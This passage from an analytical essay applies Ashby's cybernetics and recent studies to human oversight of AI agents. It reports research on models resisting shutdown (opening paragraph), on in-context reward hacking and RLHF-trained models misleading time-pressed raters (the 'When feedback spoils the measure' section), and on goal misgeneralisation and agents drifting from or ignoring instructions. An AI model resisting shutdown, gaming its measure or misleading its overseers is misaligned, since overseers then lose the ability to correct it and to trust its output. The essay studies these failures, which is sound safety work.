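Thorstad concludes that the evidence falls far short of showing that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. He notes that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single harmless task and that most of the resistance came from one model. His criticism of the larger claim is fair, but people also need to correct machines in less extreme situations, and he expects few sceptics to deny that some leading models already resist shutdown in some of these. The right wording solves the problem, but an overseer in an emergency may not have time to try four versions of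 an instruction. The results also may not hold for newer models, and OpenAI was already evaluating GPT-5.6 by July 2026.

### Observations that would favour each framing

If lateness is the main problem, shortening the delay should reduce harm even if people leave the machine's objective alone, and a machine they stop should stay stopped. The 2010 pause fits this, since prices recovered while the fund's program was still following its bad order. The control-theoretic framing would gain further support if agent incidents became much less harmful once companies could detect them within minutes, even though the companies had not changed how they train the agents. It would lose support if operators responded at once but the agents kept finding other ways to continue.

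Under the goal-specification framing, a machine's response to a correction should depend on how much the correction would hinder its objective. Researchers could test this by announcing a shutdown to some models when half their maths problems remain and to others when none do, while keeping the wording and timing of the notice the same. An optimiser that scores points for solved problems gains nothing by avoiding shutdown after the last problem. If models avoided shutdown equally often in both cases, confusion or habit would be a better explanation than pursuit of the objective.

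Researchers could also vary how reliable the overseer seems. If a robot like the one in the off-switch game were 90% sure of its action, it would defer to an overseer who had been wrong in 1% of past decisions, but not to one who had been wrong in a third of them. A model that had only misread the instruction would have no reason to treat the two overseers differently.

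## What an overseer must be able to measure and do

An overseer must be able to tell what has gone wrong and have a response that would correct it. If she lacks either, she can fail even with plenty of time and a machine that does nothing to stop her. W. Ross Ashby, who built the homeostat, analysed both requirements mathematically. Recent writers on AI oversight cite his results, sometimes to support claims that go beyond what he proved.

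### The law of requisite variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, introduced the law through a game, in a passage that *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety* reproduces. One player picks a row of a table. The other sees the row and then picks a column, hoping to get a particular letter. The first player stands for disturbances and the second for a regulator. A small table of this kind, with six disturbances and two responses, might look like this:

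| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |
| 5 | e | f |
| 6 | f | e |

The regulator can get an "a" in the first two rows but not in the other four. If she only wants as few different outcomes as possible, she can alternate between the two responses and get a, a, c, c, e, e. No strategy leaves fewer than three outcomes, because each letter appears only once in a column. With two columns, a letter can cover at most two rows, so six rows need at least three letters.

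In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of different states a system can be in, and summed up the result as "variety can destroy variety". Many authors use logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. Wang and colleagues, who apply cybernetics to AI agents, write that the remaining variety is at least the environment's variety minus the regulator's. For the table, log 6 − log 2 = log 3, which again means three outcomes.

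The proof requires that no single response turns different disturbances into the same outcome. Wang and colleagues omit this condition when they state the law, but it makes a great difference. Suppose the six rows are six faults in a factory robot, and response 2 is an off switch. Every entry in the second column is then "stopped", so an overseer with only this response would get the same outcome however many faults there were.

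An off switch is enough when stopping is an acceptable outcome, as it usually is for a factory robot. It isn't enough for an aircraft in flight, and when trading firms stopped their programs during the stock market crash of May 2010, hardly any buyers were left. The overseer also has to know when to press the switch, which requires information but not a large choice of responses.

*The Law of Requisite Variety* states that a popular stronger version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, "does not hold in general". Some disturbances die out by themselves, as when thick walls keep a short cold spell from reaching a room. The same source gives the example of a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving about at random more or moving about less. Repeated action also gives a controller more variety. Someone who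 can choose between two buttons once a minute has 1,024 possible sequences in ten minutes, so counting the buttons greatly understates what she can do.

### Whether human oversight "fails mathematically"

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, use Ashby's law to argue that unaided human oversight of AI agents "fails mathematically, not managerially". Their reason is that the variety of the agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while a person's capacity stays the same. They express this in two inequalities, the first of which is

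H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(A) is the uncertainty about what the agents will do, H(O) is the variety of the overseer's responses, and H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the agents that remains once the overseer's response is known. The right-hand side is the mutual information, which can never be larger than H(O). Every overseer therefore satisfies the inequality, even one who is asleep, so it cannot show that human oversight fails. For example, if an agent has eight equally likely behaviours, H(A) is 3 bits. A sleeping overseer never responds, so H(O) is 0 and H(A | O) is still 3, and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0.

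The second inequality can fail. It requires human variety, multiplied by a factor G for aids such as automated triage and summaries, to be at least as large as the agents' peak variety. If a person has ten possible responses and the agents can behave in a million ways, G has to be 100,000. This is the stronger version of Ashby's law again, since it assumes that a million behaviours need a million responses, but a switch that safely stops all the agents is a single response to every behaviour. Telukunta and colleagues include kill switches in their own list of controls, along with limits on which tools each agent may use.

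A simpler calculation supports their practical concern. Suppose 200 agents each take 30 actions an hour, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check an action. She can check 120 of the 6,000 actions an hour, or 2%. The shortage is real, but managers could remedy it by hiring 50 reviewers, or by asking her to approve only the most consequential actions, as Telukunta and colleagues recommend.

The variety an overseer needs also depends on what she measures. In a scenario that Telukunta and colleagues constructed from separately documented kinds of failure, one agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records that conclusion in a shared memory. Other agents read the entry and start locking accounts, and the human staff receive thousands of individually plausible tickets. An overseer who sees the entry in the shared memory can correct it instead of making thousands of decisions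 about tickets.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) state a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated", meaning the two share a structure. The title has become a slogan, which people often take to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a detailed picture of it.

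The theorem itself is narrower. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, so a regulator is better if its outcomes vary less. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each state of the system.

For example, suppose a regulator produces outcome a in 60% of cases and outcome b in 30%, and tosses a coin between them in the remaining 10%. Overall, it produces a 65% of the time and b 35% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.93 bits. If it always chose a in the remaining cases, the split would be 70% and 30%, and the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. Tossing a coin between different outcomes never gives the lowest entropy, and tossing one between responses with the same outcome complicates the regulator unnecessarily.

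The "model" is this rule that assigns a response to each state. Several states may share a response, so the rule can be much cruder than the system. A thermostat that turns the furnace on below 20 °C and off above it has only two responses for all temperatures. Its rule is a model in the theorem's sense, though few people would call it a model of the house. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-to-one relationship between the regulator and the system, which is more than the theorem requires.

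Low entropy is also a poor definition of success because it doesn't depend on which outcomes people want. Suppose one heater keeps a nursery at 35 °C every night, while another keeps it at 20 °C on half the nights and 21 °C on the rest. The temperature has zero entropy with the first heater and one bit with the second, so by the theorem's measure the first is the better regulator.

Ruffini (*The Algorithmic Regulator*, 2025) notes that critics have faulted the theorem for loose definitions and a proof that does not clearly establish its main claim. He compares it with two more precise results, one of which is the internal model principle, proved by Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham in the 1970s. Under certain conditions, a controller that completely removes the error for a class of disturbances must contain a copy of whatever generates those disturbances. The principle is most precise for linear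 systems that do not change over time.

Suppose the cruise control that needed some error to hold its throttle open instead sets the throttle by a running total of past errors. The total changes as long as any error remains, so the car can settle only at exactly the right speed. A steady slope is a constant disturbance, and the running total also stays constant when there is no error to add. In this limited sense, the controller contains a model of the slope. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller would need a component that oscillates at the same rate.

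Ruffini's own theorem covers regulators of any kind. He takes a record of the system's output with the regulator on and another with it off, and compares the lengths of the shortest computer programs that could print each. A thermostat makes the temperature record more regular, so a shorter program can print it. If the program is Δ bits shorter, Ruffini concludes that the thermostat and its surroundings probably share about Δ bits of information. The probability that the shared information falls short of Δ by k bits or more is at most a constant times 2⁻ᵏ, which for k = 10 is about a thousandth of the constant.

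This calculation treats shorter programs as more likely in advance. No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, so Ruffini suggests using file compressors as an approximation. His "model" is shared information, which need not resemble a working copy of the house. A record that reads 35 °C all night also compresses very well, so this measure can't be used to tell whether the temperature is right either.

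An overseer can still learn something from the 1970 theorem. If two situations look the same to her but call for different responses, she will treat them the same way and be wrong in at least one. She must be able to distinguish situations that require different decisions, but she does not need a complete model of the machine.

### A test on AI judges

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this idea on language models that judge other models' output. In one case, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this answer checked it three times and found nothing wrong. When the judge also saw the passages, it objected that one of them gave a price range per square foot. Without the passages, it could not tell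 whether the system was right to be cautious or had missed relevant information.

Giving judges the source documents improved their accuracy far more than using a more capable judge did. Kumar and colleagues gave 1,100 factual claims to three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They averaged each judge's accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so that guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. In another test, a judge that saw only the sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text, though it raised more false alarms. This fits the reading of the theorem that lets a model leave out whatever makes no difference to the decision.

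In the experiment closest to oversight, two language models wrote 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements such as a word limit or a compulsory keyword. A judge reported defects, the model that had written the response used the report to revise it, and a separate program counted how many requirements the revision met. Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with factual questions and arithmetic problems.

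| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met | Questions right | Arithmetic right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision yet | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the necessary material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Bare request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct report from the checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the instruction test, the judge without the material had not seen the task. Models revising from its reports fixed 90 requirements and broke 331, while models simply asked to revise fixed 98 and broke 56. In a longer run on 300 responses, results fell with each round of its feedback, from 85% at the start to 68% after the third. Acting on only its most serious complaint, which amounts to lowering the gain, reduced the loss from about 10 points to 4. It did not remove the loss because the measurement was still bad, as with the thermometer that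 always reads too high.

Because few companies would deploy a judge that has not seen the task, Kumar and colleagues also tested one that saw the user's request but not the requirements, as if the company had given the requirements in separate instructions. This judge still lowered the share of requirements met by about 8 points. On the factual questions, where the judge saw the question but not the source, its feedback did about as much damage as a bare request to revise. On arithmetic, the bare request was by far the worst option, possibly because the model had no new information and changed answers that were already correct.

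A rough calculation shows how a fairly accurate overseer can do harm. Suppose a machine already meets 84 of 100 requirements, and the overseer misjudges 25% of the met requirements and 25% of the unmet ones. She correctly reports 12 failures and wrongly reports 21. If the machine changes whatever she reports, it fixes 12 things and breaks 21. When she is equally likely to misjudge met and unmet requirements, she helps only if her error rate is lower than the machine's failure rate, which here is 16%. If the machine meets 99% of its requirements, her error rate must be below 1%.

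Real systems can do better than this, because a machine that knows the requirements can ignore a bad complaint. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, the judge had seen the task and wrongly criticised 52% of the requirements already met, yet the revisions still gained about 6 points. But simply asking for a revision produced the same gain, so the judge's reports added no measurable benefit.

All three authors work at the company Hosho. They wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant runs and tested 81. Only 32 met the standard they had set, and 50 came out in the predicted direction. The predictions were in a private repository without an independent timestamp, so outsiders cannot check when they were written, and they do not count as publicly pre-registered. The harm from uninformed feedback did recur with a judge from another company, in an additional, unplanned test.

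Every prediction that used a quantity from information theory to measure individual cases either failed or showed no effect. The most useful reports did not carry the most information. The checker's list of actual defects had the fewest distinct versions of any list of defects, but it helped most because it was correct. Ashby's distinctions helped Kumar and colleagues decide what to test, but counting variety in bits did not predict how well the oversight would work.

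### When feedback spoils the measure

The judges in these tests were wrong, but the models they judged did not set out to mislead them. A system that keeps whatever scores well can make its own measure less accurate. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) describes this problem. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to capture. In the paper's example, an agent that has to raise engagement on Twitter reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. This requires no further training because the feedback reaches the model through the text it reads.

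Training on human ratings can have a similar effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that people with limited time to check a model's answers were more likely to accept wrong ones after the model had been trained this way. The training relied on human judgment to measure the quality of answers, and it made that judgment less reliable.

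Kumar and colleagues see a parallel between their worsening results and work on training against a flawed reward. But falling pass rates alone do not show that a model has gamed its judge; the judge's approval would also have to rise while quality fell.

This matters for the remedy of leaving a safety margin. In the earlier example of a support chatbot, the company's figure of 90% included 20% of customers who had given up without writing back. The company could allow for that 20% if it stayed fixed. But suppose the company keeps whichever style of answer leads to the fewest replies, and long, tiring answers make more customers give up. A new style might help 60% and exhaust 35%, raising the company's figure to 95% while the chatbot helped fewer people. An error limit measured before the feedback started is no longer reliable, because the feedback selects for answers that make the error larger.

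### Where a faulty sensor and a wrong goal are the same problem

A thermostat set to 20 °C with a gauge that reads 3 degrees too high behaves exactly like one set to 17 °C with an accurate gauge. Watching the furnace will not reveal whether the gauge or the setting is wrong. Someone with a second thermometer can find out at once by comparing it with the gauge, because the room's temperature does not depend on what anyone wants it to be.

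Kumar and colleagues were in a similar position in the instruction test, because a program could count the requirements without asking the judge. The judge's mistake still fits either description. The judge lacked information, since it had not seen the instruction, and it had the wrong goal, since it judged the response by a general idea of good writing instead of the user's requirements. Showing it the instruction corrected both problems.

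Another test concerned news summaries. A judge that read the article scored 76.9% at distinguishing correct sentences from errors. When it also saw a correct human-written summary, its score fell to 61.8%, apparently because it rejected true sentences that weren't in that summary. One could say that the judge measured agreement with the summary instead of accuracy, or that it treated one acceptable summary as the only target. Seeing the right answer did help on questions that have only one, where agreement and accuracy are nearly the same.

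An overseer can test the sensor for a room temperature or a word limit without deciding what people should want, but cannot test a measure of how well a machine serves people that way. To show that the number of replies is a bad measure of help, the company needs some idea of what counts as help. It could telephone a sample of the customers who did not write back. Some might say they gave up, which would correct the measurement. Others might say the chatbot solved their problem but they had wanted to speak to a person, and the company would then have to reconsider what it was trying to achieve.

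## Whether trained AI systems have a goal that can be set

The trained neural network behind a chatbot has no dial for a reference value and no slot for an objective, although both framings assume that a machine has one or the other. A householder sets a thermostat by turning a dial, and a user of Newell and Simon's GPS could replace its goal formula without changing the rest of the program. If the company wants its chatbot to solve customers' problems and transfer anyone who asks for a person, it has to give the chatbot that aim some other way.

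### What training leaves behind

A neural network computes an output from an input, and its weights determine the result. During training, a separate program runs the network on examples, scores the outputs and calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this many times.

The target a network is trained towards is part of the training program. Developers can delete the scoring rule after training and the network will behave exactly as before, because it runs on its weights and no longer uses the rule. None of the weights is a setpoint that someone could raise from 90% to 95%. To change the aim, developers usually train the network further and then check whether its behaviour has changed as they wanted.

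The score affects the network only through the training examples, and several aims may fit those equally well. Suppose a network with two weights decides which way a character in a video game should run:

move = w₁ × coin + w₂ × wall

A positive result means right and a negative one means left. The coin input is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The wall input is 3 or −3, because the wall at the end of the level is bigger and easier to detect. In every training example the coin and the wall are both to the right and the correct result is 1, so any weights for which w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit the training examples perfectly. If both weights start at zero, each step changes w₂ three times as much as w₁, and training settles at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The network then relies mostly on the wall. If the coin is later placed to the left and the wall to the right, the result is −0.1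 + 0.9 = 0.8, and the character runs away from the coin.

The designers scored the right thing, and the training error fell to zero, so the training loop made no further corrections. If they add examples with the coin on the left and the wall on the right, only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 will fit all the examples.

A system prompt, the written instruction that developers place before a language model's conversation, looks more like a dial because they can rewrite it in seconds. But the network receives it as text, together with users' messages, search results and its own earlier replies. Training also determines how closely the network follows the instruction when the other text conflicts with it.

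### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this failure in a real network. An agent learned to play a simple video game called CoinRun, in which it earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Throughout training, the coin lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended objective.

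The goal here is an observer's explanation of behaviour, as it was in the 1943 paper. "Run right" and "run to a tall wall" both fitted what the agent did, and Langosco and colleagues needed more experiments to favour the first. They also found that the part of the agent that chose moves and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an engineer looking inside for a single goal would not have found one.

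Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. The remedy is easy to apply, but designers have to notice which two things the training examples fail to separate. In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. That was a mistake if the designers cared about the shape but not if they cared about the colour, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

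*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many such examples rely on very simple systems and that none comes close to the catastrophic pursuit of a wrong goal. Its author told GPT-4o to suppose it had the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and the model explained why it should not pursue this at all costs. The objection is fair about the scale of the examples, but a model's explanation is weak evidence of what it will do over a long task. In the trading tests below, some models identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it.

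### Consistent preferences in larger models

Even if nobody entered a goal, training might have produced one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They used 500 outcomes in all, and a model could answer only "A" or "B". They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that a single formula predicted the answers as well as possible:

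probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Their answers also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three options, while the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also less favourable to future changes in their own preferences, though Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

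"Utility Engineering" reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This exchange rate comes from fitting a curve, utility = a ln N + b, to the model's utilities for saving N lives in each country. If the model's utility rises only slowly with the number of lives, a modest difference between two countries' curves becomes a large ratio, and the model can appear to value nationalities very unequally. Suppose the two curves have the same slope a and differ in height by 0.7. The exchange rate is about 2 with a slope of 1 and about 10 with a slope of 0.3.

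The forced choice is a bigger problem. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gave GPT-4o a five-point scale with a neutral answer, and the model valued lives from different countries equally. On a four-point scale without the neutral answer, it valued some above others. Mazeika and colleagues had checked that the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were stable across languages, phrasings and labels, but every version still forced a choice. The ranking may be a real tendency that would affect decisions when a model has to pick one side, but this does not show that the model would act on it whenever it could.

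Two later studies support this caution. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave eight models trade-offs over topics such as shutdown, oversight and loss of computing power, and varied the stakes. Of 48 combinations of model and topic, only 5 showed meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the ranking procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The coherent rankings therefore reappeared, but the paper also reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

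If these utilities guided behaviour, designers would have good reason to inspect and change them directly, as Mazeika and colleagues propose. The researchers predicted the utilities from the activity inside larger models, and they reduced one model's political bias by modifying its utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. This is the closest any of these studies comes to resetting a goal. However, a pattern that predicts a model's answers may not cause them, and if the utilities have little effect on what an agent does, changing them will do little to direct it.

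### Systematic and erratic errors

A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested an alternative, that more intelligent systems might behave less consistently, as a "hot mess". Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose two heaters are meant to hold a room at 20 °C. One holds it at 23 °C every night, while the other holds it at 17 °C on half the nights and 23 °C on the rest. Both have an average squared error of 9, which is all bias for the first heater and all variance for the second. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence",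 which is 0 for the first heater and 1 for the second.

They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were less consistent or about the same, though this trend was noisy.

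Longer reasoning may accompany incoherence without causing it. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by the length of the reasoning, allows more than one conclusion. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were again less consistent, with similar accuracy. But a model may reason for longer when it gets confused. Incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers allowed more reasoning, which suggests that length alone does not cause incoherence.

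*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raises a more basic objection, that a high share of variance is weak evidence of whether a model has a goal. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent" even though it makes hardly any errors, while a rock is perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. A commenter on the post, apparently one of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors, agreed that some of the paper's writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

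Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Systems that optimise one fixed objective are vanishingly rare among all possible systems that change over time. This is true, but training does not pick systems at random. In one of their experiments, they trained networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a quadratic function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it steadily.

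### Agents that lose or ignore an instruction

The goals in agent tests usually come from a prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told four models to manage a simulated investment fund for either maximum profit or minimum emissions. News and emails then pushed each model towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The researchers measured goal drift as how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget that went into the right stocks. For example, a model that invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it scored 0.2.

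With a plain statement of the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 over 20 runs for each model. Adding that profit was the model's "one and only goal" significantly reduced the drift. In a harder test, models were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, though it sometimes kept a few it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

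To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. They concluded that models tend to continue the pattern of their past behaviour, though they call the evidence only suggestive. This tendency was also a likely explanation for the runaway quantities in *BioBlue*. If Arike and colleagues are right, restating the task at intervals, as Wang and colleagues recommend, may not be enough when the agent's history is full of bad examples.

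*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. Under pressure alone, all of them kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and asked them to continue it. In a separate test, they let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Of all the experiments, this one is the closest to changing a controller's setpoint while it is running.

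| Model | Continuing GPT-4o mini's drifting run | After a change of goal in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it poorly | Usually adopted the new goal |
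| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | Drifted to some extent | Kept to the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept to the old goal |

Two of these models therefore kept following an instruction that was no longer there. Menon and colleagues do not know whether the models missed the change or gave more weight to their own past decisions. Either way, an operator who checked only the system prompt would be wrong about what the agent was doing. GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently only when the prompt said that the whole budget, including existing shares, had to serve it. The researchers ran each trading test just 10 times per model, and an inherited record had a considerably different effect in a second setting, a hospital emergency room.

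These runs show why incoherence across runs is a poor guide to whether an agent pursues a goal within a single run. Suppose an agent scores 0 for drift in nine out of ten runs, but picks up a bad pattern in the tenth and scores 1. Its average is 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. By Hägele and colleagues' measure, 90% of the error is incoherence, even though the agent pursued the wrong goal throughout the failed run.

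An agent can also fail by pursuing the right goal half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities for a given goal:

(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements varied by about 10%. Suppose that two random blocks reach 15 cm on average, that the model's skill at measuring would allow 17.4 cm, and that its tower reaches 16.6 cm. The model has then gained 1.6 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its goal-directedness is about 0.67. The researchers estimated the full ability of eight models by testing them on each part of the task separately.

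Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The researchers could not measure reasoning models systematically, because those models often made up the environment's replies. Everitt and colleagues point out that models that give up early are unlikely to take extreme steps towards a goal, but an overseer may mistake a careless result for the best the model can do.

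Of these studies, only *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* clearly covers models from 2026. The tests of drift, goal-directedness and incoherent errors used models from 2025 or earlier, and the newer models in the drift tests did much better under pressure than the older ones. The exact scores from these tests are therefore probably out of date.

### Which failures a second attempt can fix

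One practical way to distinguish these failures is to repeat the task. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question. As they expected, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. If a model has a total error of 10, of which 8 is variance and 2 is squared bias, averaging eight answers cuts the error to 3. If 2 is variance and 8 is squared bias, the error falls only to 8.25.

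Erratic failure supports the control-theoretic framing, because operators can reduce it with repeated attempts, checks and restarts without changing the goal. An agent that has picked up a bad pattern may do well if it is restarted with a clean record. But operators can't average the results of repeated attempts when each attempt takes effect immediately, as a share purchase does, so in many tasks the correction has to come before the action.

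The CoinRun agent supports the goal-specification framing. In a hundred attempts, it would mostly have ended at the same wall, and a faster response to its mistakes would not have changed its aim, so the designers had to change its training. An operator whose agent keeps following an old instruction faces a mixture of the two problems, because the new goal is correct but the agent doesn't respond to it. She needs to notice this from its actions, stop the agent and make sure the new goal takes effect.

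Even the evidence for erratic failure depends on someone having specified the right answer, because bias is defined only relative to a target. Hägele and colleagues therefore chose tasks with clear answers. They worry that if designers specified the training objective badly, the resulting bias would make up most of the error as models became more capable, because other kinds of error would shrink.
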